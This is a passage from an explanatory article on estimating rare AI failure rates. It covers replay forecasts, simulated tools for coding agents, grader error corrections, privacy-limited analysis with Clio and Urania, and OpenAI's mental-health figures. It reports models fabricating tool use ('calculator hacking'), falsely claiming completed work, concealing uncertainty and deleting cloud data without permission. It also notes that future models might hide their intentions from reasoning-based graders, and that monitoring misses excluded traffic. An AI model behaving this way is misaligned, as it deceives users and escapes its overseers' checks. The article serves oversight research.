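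The same failure later produced the method's largest error for GPT-5.4. The replays predicted calculator hacking in 1.7 of every 100,000 turns, but the live rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. A chatbot with 50 million assistant turns a week would have 17,600 cases a week instead of the predicted 850. GPT-5.2's rate had been 11.0, so a developer relying on the prediction would have expected a large improvement, but the rate more than tripled.

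Pretending to search the web is fairly harmless. An error of the same size would be much more serious for advice on suicide. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the current method.

### Where the errors come from

A forecast can be wrong because the replay environment differs from the real product or because people's conversations have changed. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues waited until GPT-5.4 was in use and then had it replay its own conversations. This gives three rates for each category:

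- A is the forecast, from GPT-5.4 replaying GPT-5.2's conversations.
- B is the rate when GPT-5.4 replays its own conversations.
- C is GPT-5.4's live rate.

The total error is then a product:

A / C = (A / B) × (B / C).

B and C come from the same model and traffic, so apart from chance, any gap between them comes from the replay environment. A and B come from the same model and environment, so a gap between them comes from the different prefixes.

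The two errors can offset each other. Suppose the environment halves the measured rate (B/C = 0.5) while the old prefixes raise it by half (A/B = 1.5). The forecast is then 75% of the live rate, which looks fairly accurate. Completely repairing the environment would make the forecast 50% too high. A developer who looked only at the total error might conclude that the repair had made things worse.

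In the GPT-5.4 test, the environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5, so the environment alone must have made the calculator-hacking forecast at least eight times too low.

Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was software that sampled replies differently from the real product, and have since fixed this. Tools are a harder problem because a web search may return different results weeks later. Removing personal details from the old conversations can also distort a replay. In the GPT-5.5 system card, OpenAI suggests that this may have led its grader to wrongly report fabricated facts, possibly more often for one model than another.

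The environment had a larger effect than changes in the prefixes, which is good news because engineers can improve the environment but can't collect future conversations in advance. The prefixes mattered less even though the GPT-5.2 conversations ended on 31 January, almost six weeks before the measurement of GPT-5.4 began on 12 March. Live rates also varied within the lifetime of a single model, and Williams and colleagues concluded that more recent prefixes would probably have given better forecasts.

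But successive GPT-5 models were similar products, and people probably used them in similar ways. Williams and colleagues warn against assuming the method would work after a sudden change in what a model can do. If a new model were the first that could manage people's bank accounts, old conversations would contain few requests to do that, and the prefixes could easily become the larger source of error.

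A developer also can't calculate B or C before release, because both depend on the new model's live traffic. The developer can instead have the old model replay its own conversations and compare the result with the old model's live rate. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports this check for GPT-5.5. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. Some of the errors for misaligned behaviour were too large to be due to chance.

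### Simulating tools for agents

The replay environment is especially hard to build for agents. A coding agent may read files, run programs and send requests over a network, and each result affects what it does next. A developer usually can't restore everything to how it was during the original conversation. It also can't let an unreleased model act on live systems, because the model might delete data or leak secrets, which are the kinds of failure the developer wants to detect before release.

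Williams and colleagues address this by having another language model simulate the tools. When the agent issues a command, the simulator writes the response the real tool would have given. They tested this method on about 120,000 runs in which OpenAI staff used Codex, the company's coding agent.

A simulator with nothing to go on has to invent the contents of files it has never seen. Williams and colleagues therefore gave theirs four kinds of help:

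- The original run lets it repeat a tool's real response when the new model issues the same command.
- A copy of the code as it stood at the time lets it run many commands for real, inside an isolated container.
- A database of past commands and responses shows it what a tool's output usually looks like.
- Read-only access to network services lets it look up information without changing anything.

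The original run also records accidents, such as a brief service outage, which matter because unexpected tool failures often lead models to misbehave. The original run is less useful when the new model acts very differently from the old one.

To measure realism, the researchers showed GPT-5.4 a real run and a simulated one in random order and asked it to pick the real one. When the simulator had no extra help, GPT-5.4 picked the simulated run 11.6% of the time. When the simulator had all four kinds of help, this rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers had improved the simulator and the judge in turn over eight rounds, so the result was not simply due to a weak judge.

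The result still depends on the judge. When OpenAI repeated the comparison for GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable GPT-5.6 model, with Sol as the judge, the simulated run won 42% of the time. Convincing runs may also give the wrong failure rate. An agent that misbehaves only when it finds a password in an unexpected place will not misbehave if the simulator writes believable files without passwords.

Comparing failure rates is a better test. OpenAI had GPT-5.4 replay its own internal coding traffic with simulated tools, and the simulated rates of misaligned behaviour were only just within the margin of error of the real ones. The simulation predicted more serious misaligned actions, such as deleting cloud data without asking, for GPT-5.6 Sol than for GPT-5.5. Monitoring of real internal use showed increases of similar size. This is encouraging, but some of the replayed runs came from an early version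 of Sol, so the prediction did not rely only on its predecessor's traffic.

The simulation can also suggest that a new model is an improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in a replay of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, graders flagged serious misaligned behaviour about half as often for GPT-6 Astra as for GPT-5.6 Sol. But if the older model's rate was close to the 0.01% found for GPT-5.5 at OpenAI's second-highest severity level, 54,000 tasks would produce only about five flags, and a drop from five to two or three could easily be chance.

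### Forecasts in system cards

OpenAI now publishes replay forecasts when it releases a model. In the GPT-5.5 system card, OpenAI called the method experimental and warned that its biases are sometimes significant. Previously, OpenAI compared a replay of the new model with the old model's live rate. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it had both the new model and GPT-5.5 replay GPT-5.5's conversations, then compared the two results.

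Comparing the new model with an older one in the same simulated environment removes any error that affects both equally. If the environment halves the measured rate for each model, the ratio between the rates is still correct. The comparison doesn't help if the error affects only one model, for example because only the new one often uses a badly simulated tool.

The comparison predicted that sexual content would rise from about 0.05% to 0.07% of turns and that bad responses about mental health would fall from about 0.03% to 0.02%. It found no other significant change in disallowed content. For misaligned behaviour, it predicted that concealed uncertainty would fall by 10% and false claims to have completed work by about 30%. It found no calculator hacking, but an earlier replay had badly underestimated that behaviour, so this result deserves some caution.

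OpenAI counted a change as significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 10% of the time, and did not adjust for testing many categories. With 20 categories and no real changes, this test could flag up to two categories on average, so some of these predicted changes may be noise.

OpenAI could not use its forecasts for GPT-5.5 as another test of the method, because it changed its replay system so much after making them that it could not fairly compare them with the model's live rates. The forecast rate of harassment fell from about 56 per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.5 to 8.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But when OpenAI compared the two models directly, it found no significant difference in harassment, so most of the apparent improvement probably came from changes in how OpenAI measured harassment.

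A developer could avoid this problem by keeping a copy of the old system and graders and running them on a sample of the new traffic. That would cost extra, but without it the developer can't check the forecasts, which is the fifth step of the method.

### Whether live measurement is still the only way

Deployment simulation shows that developers can estimate a failure rate before release if the failure occurs tens of times per million turns. The forecast from the replays was that GPT-5.4 would give unsafe help with self-harm in 55 of every million turns, and the live rate was 37. For reinforcing delusions, the forecast was 31 and the live rate was 52. Of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4, 15 were within a factor of two of the live rate, compared with 13 when the old rates were used as forecasts. Williams and colleagues made these revised forecasts after the release, but they used only GPT-5.2's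 conversations and had not yet seen the live results, so a developer with the improved replay system could have made the same forecasts beforehand.

Replays also weaken the objections about test prompts. The prompts come from real use, and models seem to classify replays as tests about as often as they do real conversations. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of replays as tests, compared with 5.4% of real traffic.

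Yet the method needs live traffic both before and after the forecast. The prefixes come from conversations with an earlier model, so a company launching its first chatbot has none of its own. It could replay public chats, as *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) did with OpenAI's models, but the forecasts are less accurate. OpenAI learned that its forecast for calculator hacking was 21 times too low only by comparing it with the live rate. Developers can therefore use replays to make decisions before release, but they need live measurement to learn how much to trust them.

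For much rarer failures, replays have the same difficulty as any other sample. OpenAI says that its experiments could not be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, the chance of seeing it at least once in a million replays is

1 − (1 − 0.0000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 9.5%.

It would take about 30 million replays to have a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once. A large developer might be able to afford that, and no user would receive the dangerous replies. But one case would give only a very rough estimate of the failure rate, and checking that estimate after release would require grading a similarly large number of live conversations.

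Williams and colleagues suggest choosing prefixes that are more likely to lead to failure and then correcting for that choice, as in importance sampling. This could considerably reduce the number of replays if the developer knew which prefixes to choose. It would not help with a failure that depends on a new feature if the old conversations contain nothing that would lead the model to use that feature dangerously.

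## Detection errors when nearly every case is harmless

Live counts and replays both depend on graders, which can miss real failures or flag harmless replies. A grader's recall is the share of real failures it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless replies it flags. When failures are rare, false positives usually distort the estimate far more than missed failures do.

Suppose a failure occurs in 10 of every million turns, and the grader has 80% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. In a million turns, it flags 8 of the 10 real failures and about 1,000 of the other 999,990 turns. A developer who counted every flag as a failure would report about 1,008 failures per million, roughly a hundred times too many. Precision, the share of flags that are real failures, is 8/1,008, or about 0.8%.

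OpenAI compares detecting rare AI failures to medical testing. If a disease affects one person in 10,000, even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

Overall accuracy is a poor guide here. The grader in this example labels 99.9% of turns correctly, but a program that never flagged anything would label 99.999% correctly. Agreement with humans can mislead for a similar reason. Akpinar and colleagues compared their model's labels with 2,959 judgements by one human annotator and found 92.4% agreement. They had chosen the test cases to include enough examples of the worrying behaviours, and they warn that the figure does not describe accuracy across all conversations.

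False positives also make changes in the true rate harder to detect. If the true rate doubles to 20 per million, flags rise only from 1,008 to 1,016 per million. To detect that rise with 80% power, a developer would need about 250 million turns in each period, compared with about 3 million if there were no false positives.

Social media companies have the same problem with harmful posts. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how Pinterest uses a language model to estimate what share of views go to posts that break its rules. For a true rate θ, recall r and false-positive rate f, they give the relative error as approximately

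f/θ − (1 − r + f).

In the example, this is 100 − 0.2, so the error is almost 100 times the true rate. Missed cases can at worst reduce an estimate to zero, but false positives can multiply it many times over. Pinterest therefore adjusts its prompts to minimize the false-positive rate while keeping recall acceptable.

### Correcting the flag rate

A developer who knows the grader's error rates can work backwards from the flags. The flag rate is the sum of the real failures that the grader catches and the harmless replies that it wrongly flags:

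flag rate = r × θ + f × (1 − θ).

Solving for θ gives

true rate = (flag rate − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate).

Walter Rogan and Betsy Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language models used as graders. In the example, the exact flag rate is 0.00100799, so the formula gives

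(0.00100799 − 0.001) / (0.8 − 0.001) = 0.00001,

which is the correct rate of 10 per million. The table shows what happens if the developer misjudges the grader slightly.

| Assumed false-positive rate | Assumed recall | Corrected rate per million |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (correct) | 80% (correct) | 10 |
| 0.1% | 60% | 13.3 |
| 0.1% | 100% | 8.0 |
| 0.099% | 80% | 22.5 |
| 0.101% | 80% | −2.5 |

Misjudging recall badly changes the estimated failure rate by a third or less, but misjudging the false-positive rate by 0.001 percentage points either more than doubles the estimate or makes it negative.

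The problem here is that the flag rate and the false-positive rate are almost equal, so a tiny error in either one is large compared with the difference between them. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns of a different problem, in which the correction becomes unstable when recall is close to the false-positive rate because the formula then divides by a very small number. That doesn't apply here, since the formula divides by 0.799.

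To estimate the false-positive rate to within 0.001 percentage points at 95% confidence, reviewers would have to label about 38 million random harmless replies. A random sample that large would contain about 380 real failures, so the developer could count them directly and would not need the correction.

Negative estimates occur in practice. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) studies language models that recommend items missing from a catalogue. For the film catalogue MovieLens, three of the four corrected estimates were negative because one of the grader's error rates was estimated from only three labelled examples.

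*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) replaces any negative estimate with zero, a common remedy. Its classifier wrongly flagged 3 of 94 cases, so any flag rate below 3.2% becomes an estimate of zero. When failures are rare, this could lead a developer to report that something never happens when it happens 10 times per million. An interval around the estimate would help if it included both the sampling error and the uncertainty about the grader's error rates.

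At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues correct the measured rate only when the false-positive rate is at least about a tenth of it. In the example, the false-positive rate is 99% of the measured rate, so the correction would always be needed but rarely reliable.

### Reviewing every flag

Measuring in two stages is more practical. A cheap grader screens all the traffic, then careful reviewers check every reply it flags. In the example, the reviewers would read 1,008 replies per million turns and confirm 8 as real failures.

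For the invented chatbot, the same grader would produce about 50,500 flags a week, including 480 of the 600 dangerous replies about medicines. At two minutes per flag, checking them all would take about 42 people working full-time. The developer could instead check a random tenth of the flags, confirm about 48 dangerous replies and multiply by ten. That would cut the work by 90% and estimate the number of dangerous replies among the flags to within about 28%.

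The reviewers also have to be very accurate. If they wrongly confirmed 1% of the 1,000 false flags per million, they would add 10 false failures to the 8 real ones. Their cases would also be unusually difficult, because the wrongly flagged replies have already misled one grader. Dobi and colleagues report that when experts review Pinterest's false positives, they typically find material close to what the rules forbid.

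Even perfect reviewers would report only 8 failures per million turns, because the grader did not flag the other 2. The developer could divide 8 by the grader's recall of 0.8 to get 10, but measuring recall requires finding the failures that the grader missed among almost a million unflagged turns.

If reviewers read 10,000 random unflagged turns and find no failures, the rule of three implies that the grader could still be missing up to 300 failures per million turns. Since it catches 8 per million, its recall could be as low as 2.6%. To show that recall was at least 50%, the reviewers would have to read about 375,000 unflagged turns without finding a failure. To find ten missed failures, they would have to read about 5 million.

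Developers can measure recall with less effort on a collection of known failures, but such a collection leaves out the kinds of failure that nobody has recognised yet, which may also be the kinds the grader is worst at detecting.

In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) had people read the transcripts in full. Their company, Lumivate, makes a chatbot that takes food and drink orders. In one batch of 100 test conversations, the reviewers confirmed 23 separate defects, while the automatic check meant to block bad versions flagged nothing. The prevalence correction can't help here because, with no flags and no false positives, it gives zero whatever the true rate is.

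In a set of 220 conversations, the grader wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125. Of these notes, 114 described problems with order confirmation or the shopping cart, but the scoring form had no suitable category, so the grader recorded 113 of them under "brand voice". The automatic check didn't use the brand voice scores. This result is therefore weaker evidence about language models as graders than the paper's title suggests. Recall depends on the whole measuring system, so a developer should test every step between the grader's reading and the published count.

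Zhang and colleagues also found that problems within a single reply were easier to catch than problems spread over several turns. If a customer mentions a dairy allergy and then confirms an order containing milk, the final reply may look fine to a grader that doesn't connect the order to the allergy. Harmful advice that builds up over a long conversation could be hard to detect for the same reason.

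### Combining human and model labels

Reviewers find more failures if they concentrate on suspicious cases. Pinterest chooses posts based on their number of views and a risk score from another model, then reweights the posts to correct for this uneven selection, as in importance sampling. Even posts with low scores have some chance of being chosen.

Dobi and colleagues report that using the risk score to choose samples raised the share of violations in them by a factor of 6 to 11, depending on the policy. In a simulation, moderately favoring high scores narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%. Favoring them much more strongly made the interval 2.9 times wider than moderately favoring them did, because a few low-scoring violations then had very large weights.

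Pinterest's published settings probably apply to behaviour much more common than a one-in-100,000 failure. For one policy, the company labels 100,000 posts a day and can typically detect a weekly change of 6.5%. Detecting a change that small requires hundreds of violations in each day's sample. If violations occurred at a rate of one in 100,000, a daily sample with 11 times the usual share of them would contain only about 11.

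Another approach is prediction-powered inference, which combines a few human labels with many model labels. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) sets out the method. People label a small random sample, and the model labels both that sample and a much larger one. Counting a failure as 1 and a harmless reply as 0,

estimate = λ × (model's flag rate in the large sample) + average of (human label − λ × model label) in the small sample.

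The number λ controls how much weight the estimate gives the model's labels. If λ is zero, the estimate uses only the human labels. For any fixed λ, the estimate is correct on average even if the model flags far too many cases, because the excess flags raise the first term and lower the second by the same amount.

This works well for common failures. If 10% of replies are failures and the grader has 80% recall and a 5% false-positive rate, the best choice of λ reduces the human labels needed by about 46%, provided model labels are unlimited. For the failure that occurs 10 times per million, the saving is only about 0.6%, because fewer than one in a hundred flags is correct and a flag is therefore very weak evidence of what a human would decide.

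Newer methods choose more carefully which cases people label. *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), designed for monitoring after deployment, combines several models' predictions and chooses cases for human labelling as it goes. It extends an earlier method that concentrates human labels where a model is uncertain. Such methods can still miss failures that a model confidently labels as harmless.

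*Pro-Active Inference* (2026) found severe undercoverage in one of its tests, meaning the confidence intervals contained the true value much less often than they should have. It links this to the difficulty of measuring rare events with few labels. A plausible explanation is that a small labelled sample often contains none of the missed failures, so the interval comes out too narrow. For a severe failure, a wrongly narrow interval could be worse than no estimate.

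### OpenAI's mental-health estimates

In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates of how often ChatGPT users showed three kinds of worrying sign.

| Possible sign | Users active in a week | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The two figures for suicide use different definitions. The user figure covers explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message figure also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. The rows can't be added together because one person can show several signs. All the figures describe the user's situation, not how often ChatGPT responded badly.

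Gizmodo used OpenAI's totals to convert the percentages for psychosis and mania into about 560,000 people and 1.8 million messages a week. Those counts look more precise than they are. OpenAI called the analysis initial and warned that small differences in measurement could greatly change the results. It also said that catching a useful share of the real cases means accepting some false positives, but it did not report precision or recall.

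The estimate of 0.01% is 100 messages per million. If OpenAI's system wrongly flagged just 50 of every million harmless messages, and the company did not correct for this, half of the reported cases would be false. Missed cases would instead make the estimate too low, so without the error rates nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether it is too high or too low.

OpenAI also asked clinicians to judge whether ChatGPT's responses in serious mental-health situations were desirable, and they agreed with one another 71 to 77% of the time. This disagreement limits what careful review of difficult responses can achieve, though clinicians would presumably agree about almost all of ChatGPT's ordinary replies. The clinicians were judging the quality of responses, so their agreement rate doesn't show how well anyone can recognise psychosis from a message.

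Because the relevant conversations are rare, OpenAI also relies on offline tests. The tests focus on difficult cases and rate responses on several safety conditions, which the company says helps it measure progress more precisely. OpenAI published both kinds of results for an update to GPT-5. The table shows the offline scores as failure rates.

| Area | Offline failures, before and after | Fall offline | Estimated fall in production |
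|---|---|---|---|
| Severe mental-health symptoms | 73% to 8% | 89% | 65% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 23% to 9% | 61% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% to 3% | 94% | about 80% |

Both the tests and the production data showed large improvements in all three areas. In two of them, the failure rate fell less in production than in the tests. This could mean that the tests overstated the progress, but grader errors might also explain part of the gap. If half the flags before the update were false positives, and their number stayed the same afterwards, removing 90% of the real failures would reduce the total number of flags by only 45%. A grader that missed the same share of failures before and after the update would not affect the percentage fall.

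OpenAI doesn't appear to have published newer estimates of how common these signs are. In August 2026, NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* still applied the October 2025 figure of 0.15% to 900 million users to get over 1.35 million people a week expressing suicidal plans or intent. That calculation assumes the share had not changed in ten months.

OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) presents a set of tests that more than 80 mental-health experts helped develop. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI pone a prueba las respuestas de la IA sobre salud mental*, the set contains 1,215 synthetic conversations, 28.3% of which are emergencies, and its developers warn that the mix of topics doesn't match real use of ChatGPT.

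Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reports that OpenAI's newer models followed its safety policies in about 99% of responses in long simulated conversations about self-harm, compared with 86% for an earlier model. Like other offline results, these figures don't measure how often the models fail in live use.

### How Clio exposed classifier errors

Anthropic also used Clio to look for patterns in its safety classifiers' mistakes. For each cluster of conversations, Tamkin and colleagues compared Claude's average score for how concerning the conversations were with the share of them that the classifiers flagged.

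The two measures had a correlation of 0.71 across clusters, so the concern scores accounted for about half of the variation in flag rates. The researchers then looked at the clusters where the two measures disagreed.

Some clusters had many flags but low concern scores. The classifiers wrongly flagged requests for help with CVs, perhaps because these contain many personal details. They also flagged programming questions about security and the combat statistics of creatures in the game Dungeons & Dragons.

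In other clusters, the classifiers seemed to miss harmful requests. They flagged only 60% of conversations in a cluster about writing an uncensored novel with extreme sexual and violent content, and 31% in one about unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes. They also often missed translations of sexually explicit material.

The 31% is not the classifiers' recall, because some conversations in the cluster may have been acceptable. Tamkin and colleagues also treated Claude's concern scores as correct, so they would have missed any mistake that Claude shared with the classifiers. And a missed flag doesn't mean the user received anything harmful, since Claude may have refused.

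Still, the comparison with Clio was useful because it showed which subjects led to classifier errors. Suppose 1% of a chatbot's conversations were about CVs and a classifier wrongly flagged 5% of them. That would produce 500 false flags per million conversations, far more than the number of true cases of a rare failure. Correcting this error could greatly improve the estimate. But since Clio can't reliably pick out rare failures, the comparison won't reveal most of the missed cases that matter when estimating how often such failures occur.

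### Graders that rely on the model's reasoning

Deception is especially hard to grade because it depends on what information the model had when it replied. A chatbot that wrongly says it checked a source may have made a mistake, but the same reply is deceptive if its reasoning before the answer includes a note that it never opened the source.

For this reason, Williams and colleagues gave their graders the model's full reasoning when measuring misaligned behaviour. This works only if the reasoning reveals the model's intentions. They think it generally does today, but warn that future models may write reasoning that is harder to read, leave out important steps or learn to hide their intentions.

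Such a change would reduce the graders' recall. If recall fell from 80% to 40%, they would catch half as many cases of deception, and the measured rate could halve even though the model remained just as deceptive. A developer might mistake this for an improvement, especially if it had just trained the new model to be more honest.

Williams and colleagues tested how much graders' access to the reasoning mattered when they replayed public conversations. The average error of their forecasts for misaligned behaviour was a factor of 2.5 when graders could see the reasoning and 3.1 when they could not. The difference was not statistically significant, but the comparison was noisy, so this is weak evidence that graders can do without the reasoning. The researchers also compared both forecasts with live rates from graders that could see the reasoning, so none of the figures would include deception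 that left no trace in the reasoning.

### When a new grader or definition looks like drift

An apparent change in a tail rate may come from the measurement. If the false-positive rate in the earlier example rises from 0.1% to 0.101%, flags increase by 10 per million. A developer who still used the old error rates in the correction would conclude that the failure rate had more than doubled, from 10 to 22.5 per million.

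Dobi and colleagues therefore suspect an error when the measured rate rises sharply. Pinterest reruns its grading model on the same posts and sends those that most affect the estimate to experts. If the model was at fault, the company updates the error rates and corrects the estimates for the affected days. It also keeps fixed versions of the model where it can, because providers update their models and recall varies considerably between them.

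A fixed grader may make different mistakes when the model it grades changes. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* notes that reusing a grader's measured error rates for a new model requires assuming that the grader behaves the same way with both models. Longer warnings in the new model's replies, for instance, might make dangerous advice harder to spot. The developer should label some of the new model's replies before relying on the old error rates.

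Changes in definition can affect the measured rate even more than changes in error rates do. epocrates' *Defining mental health use of AI* (2026) describes some analyses in which mental-health conversations with AI are vanishingly rare and others in which emotional reliance on chatbots is almost routine. If a developer counted only explicit signs of suicidal thinking one month and included implicit signs the next, the rate would rise even if users wrote the same things.

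OpenAI warns that its future mental-health figures may not be comparable with past ones because its definitions and tools keep changing. Dobi and colleagues keep Pinterest's figures comparable by periodically relabelling older samples, but a chatbot developer can do this only if it still has the old conversations and is allowed to relabel them.

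## What privacy rules and excluded traffic hide

Privacy rules can stop a developer from relabelling old conversations. They also limit which current conversations the developer analyses, how much detail its analysts see, and what people outside the company can check. A larger sample can help when aggregation hides rare events, but not when those events occur in conversations that nobody analyses.

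### Traffic that nobody analyses

Williams and colleagues measured OpenAI's live failure rates on ChatGPT conversations from users who let the company use their data to improve its models. Their main analysis left out:

- users who don't allow this
- Temporary Chats, which ChatGPT doesn't save to the user's history
- ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organisations
- API traffic, which comes from other companies' software running on OpenAI's models
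- Codex traffic, apart from the separate test on staff coding runs
- OpenAI employees' conversations
- conversations with file attachments.

Attachments were missing because the researchers' software couldn't process them. The study also covered only the "Thinking" versions of the GPT-5 models. Williams and colleagues say their rates best represent "this filtered slice of production traffic".

Clio's published research has similar gaps. Tamkin and colleagues analysed conversations from the Free and Pro versions of Claude.ai and excluded Team, Enterprise and API customers. Anthropic also runs Clio on some API traffic for safety investigations, but the paper doesn't include those results. These investigations also exclude certain accounts, such as trusted organisations whose agreements say Anthropic will not retain their data.

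The overall failure rate is a weighted average:

overall rate = visible share × visible rate + hidden share × hidden rate.

Suppose a developer can analyse 70% of its traffic and finds 10 failures per million conversations there. If the hidden 30% fails five times as often, the overall rate is

0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 50 = 22 per million.

The table shows how the answer depends on the hidden traffic.

| Failure rate in the hidden 30% | Overall rate per million |
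|---|---|
| Zero | 7 |
| Half the visible rate | 8.5 |
| Same as the visible rate | 10 |
| Five times the visible rate | 22 |
| Twenty times the visible rate | 67 |

The visible rate overstates the overall rate by at most 43% if the hidden traffic is safer than the rest, but it can be several times too low if the hidden traffic is more dangerous. Grading more visible conversations would make the developer more confident in the visible rate without bringing it closer to the overall rate. With 700 failures in 70 million visible conversations, the 95% interval would run from about 9.3 to 10.7 per million, well below 22.

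The direction of the bias probably differs between failures. Someone ashamed of a problem may prefer a temporary chat, so the visible rate of bad mental-health advice could be too low. A company that uses a chatbot to summarise contracts will rarely trigger that failure, so leaving out business customers would push the visible rate up. Attachments could matter for the invented chatbot that gives bad advice about medicines, since some users would upload a photo of two packets instead of typing the names. These are all guesses, and neither company's paper compares failure rates in the included and excluded traffic.

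A developer could reduce the uncertainty by publishing the share of traffic it was able to analyse. If 30% of traffic is hidden, the failure rate in that traffic has to be about 4.3 times the visible rate for the overall rate to be double the visible rate. If 70% is hidden, a failure rate about 2.4 times the visible rate is enough.

Exclusions depend on a developer's terms and its users' settings, both of which can change. Williams and colleagues list privacy updates as one reason the conversations available for a replay may differ from those a new model will face. A change in settings can also lower the measured failure rate without making the model safer. Suppose the developer above could at first analyse all its traffic, and measured 22 failures per million. If the users who produce the riskiest 30% of traffic then opted out, the measured rate would fall to 10 per million, although the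 model was failing as often as before.

Limits on how long a developer keeps conversations also hide past failures. A developer that deletes logs after 30 days and recognises a new kind of failure on day 90 can measure it only from day 60 onwards, so it can't tell whether the failure began with the latest model or existed before it.

### Rare events lost in aggregation

Some conversations reach the analysis but lose the detail that matters, partly because Clio requires a minimum number of accounts per cluster. A sample of a million conversations contains a one-in-a-million event once on average, and has only about a 0.4% chance of containing it five or more times. Even a minimum of five accounts would therefore remove the event almost every time.

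With a minimum of 20 accounts, the developer would need about 20 million conversations to expect 20 cases. Those cases would all have to come from different accounts, and Clio would have to put them in the same cluster.

More often, a rare failure would probably end up in a large cluster of ordinary conversations. Clio would keep that cluster, but the cluster's description would be unlikely to mention the failure. The model that writes the description reads only 50 summaries from each cluster, so in a cluster of 1,000 conversations, it has a 5% chance of reading the summary of any particular conversation. It is also instructed to choose a name that reflects most of the cluster.

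Tamkin and colleagues accept this limit for rare patterns and warn that Clio's privacy measures may also hide some important clusters about public figures or organisations. Frequent failures can therefore be hidden too. If a chatbot regularly repeated a false accusation against a business with 15 employees, Clio's rules would treat the business's name as private information, and analysts might see only that people were asking about local companies.

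A grader for a known failure avoids most of this loss if it reads the full conversation before anything is removed. Then only a count has to leave the secure system, and a count reveals much less about individuals than a written description.

### Differential privacy

Even a count can reveal something about one person. If a developer published the number of users in a small town who had discussed suicide, and the number rose by one after a new person joined, neighbours might guess who it was. Differential privacy prevents this by adding enough random noise that the published result would be almost as likely with or without any one person's data.

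Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, give the standard definition. Let x and x′ be two datasets that differ by one record, and let M be the randomised procedure that produces the published result. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set of possible results E,

Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ.

A smaller ε gives stronger privacy. When ε is 1 and δ is zero, adding or removing one record can make any result at most 2.7 times as likely. A nonzero δ, which is normally tiny, allows for a small chance that this limit fails.

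Before publishing a count, a developer can add noise from a Laplace distribution, which peaks sharply at zero and falls off exponentially on both sides. If each conversation changes the count by at most 1, the noise needs a standard deviation of √2/ε, or about 1.4 when ε is 1.

The invented chatbot gives dangerous advice about medicines in 200 conversations a week. Chance alone makes such a count vary with a standard deviation of about 14, so noise of 1.4 hardly affects the estimate. Because one person may have several of these conversations, the developer could count at most five per person and increase the noise to 7. That would protect everything a person contributed to the count, and the noise would still be only half the chance variation. Differential privacy therefore reduces accuracy only slightly when the developer knows what to count and has enough traffic to find many cases.

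Written descriptions like Clio's are much harder to protect than numbers. A program can add a measured amount of noise to a number, but there is no obvious way to do that to a sentence. A language model that reads 50 summaries might also copy an unusual detail from one of them, and nobody can calculate in advance how likely that is.

Discovering new patterns has a further difficulty, because the existence of a description can itself reveal someone's conversation. If only one person has ever asked a chatbot about a certain crime, publishing "questions about" that crime gives the person away whatever number stands beside it. The developer has to withhold every description whose noisy count is below some threshold T. With Laplace noise, a description that fits only one conversation gets past the threshold with probability

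½ × e^(−ε(T − 1)).

Setting this equal to δ gives

T = 1 + ln(1/(2δ)) / ε.

For ε = 1 and δ = one in 100 million, T is about 18.7. A pattern therefore needs about 19 conversations to have an even chance of appearing.

Suppose the 200 dangerous conversations involve 20 pairs of medicines, with ten conversations about each pair. A developer that already counts dangerous medicine advice adds all the conversations together and publishes a figure close to 200. But if a developer is looking for unknown patterns and its system describes each pair separately, the same conversations form 20 patterns of ten. Each pattern has less than a one-in-10,000 chance of passing the threshold, so the developer would almost certainly see none of them.

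### Urania, a private alternative to Clio

Liu and colleagues at Google built Urania to produce descriptions like Clio's with a formal privacy guarantee. They point out that Clio's protection depends on language models following instructions, which may work less well with future models.

Urania also groups conversations by their embeddings, but it uses a differentially private form of k-means that adds noise when placing the cluster centres. It then adds noise to the size of each cluster and skips any whose noisy size is too small. For each remaining cluster, a language model reads a sample of conversations and picks up to five keywords per conversation from a fixed list of about 200. Urania adds noise to the keyword counts and keeps the most frequent keywords. Another model writes the cluster's description from these keywords alone.

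This last step prevents copied details, since the model can't repeat something it never read. But if no keyword on the list fits a new kind of failure, Urania's description can't mention it, however large the cluster.

Liu and colleagues tested Urania on a public collection of chats. They ran a simplified, non-private version of Clio on the same chats and measured what share of its topics Urania recovered. In the table, ε is the sum of the ε values for Urania's steps, including the step that builds the keyword list.

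| Total ε | Topics recovered |
|---|---|
| No noise | 91% |
| 17 | 72% |
| 14 | 46% |
| 8 | 27% |
| 5 | 8% |

The best private result has a very weak privacy guarantee. At ε = 17, one conversation could in principle make a result 24 million times as likely. At ε = 5 the factor is still almost 150, and Urania misses more than nine topics in ten. The guarantee describes the worst case, so the typical leak could be far smaller, but the purpose of a formal guarantee is to avoid relying on typical cases.

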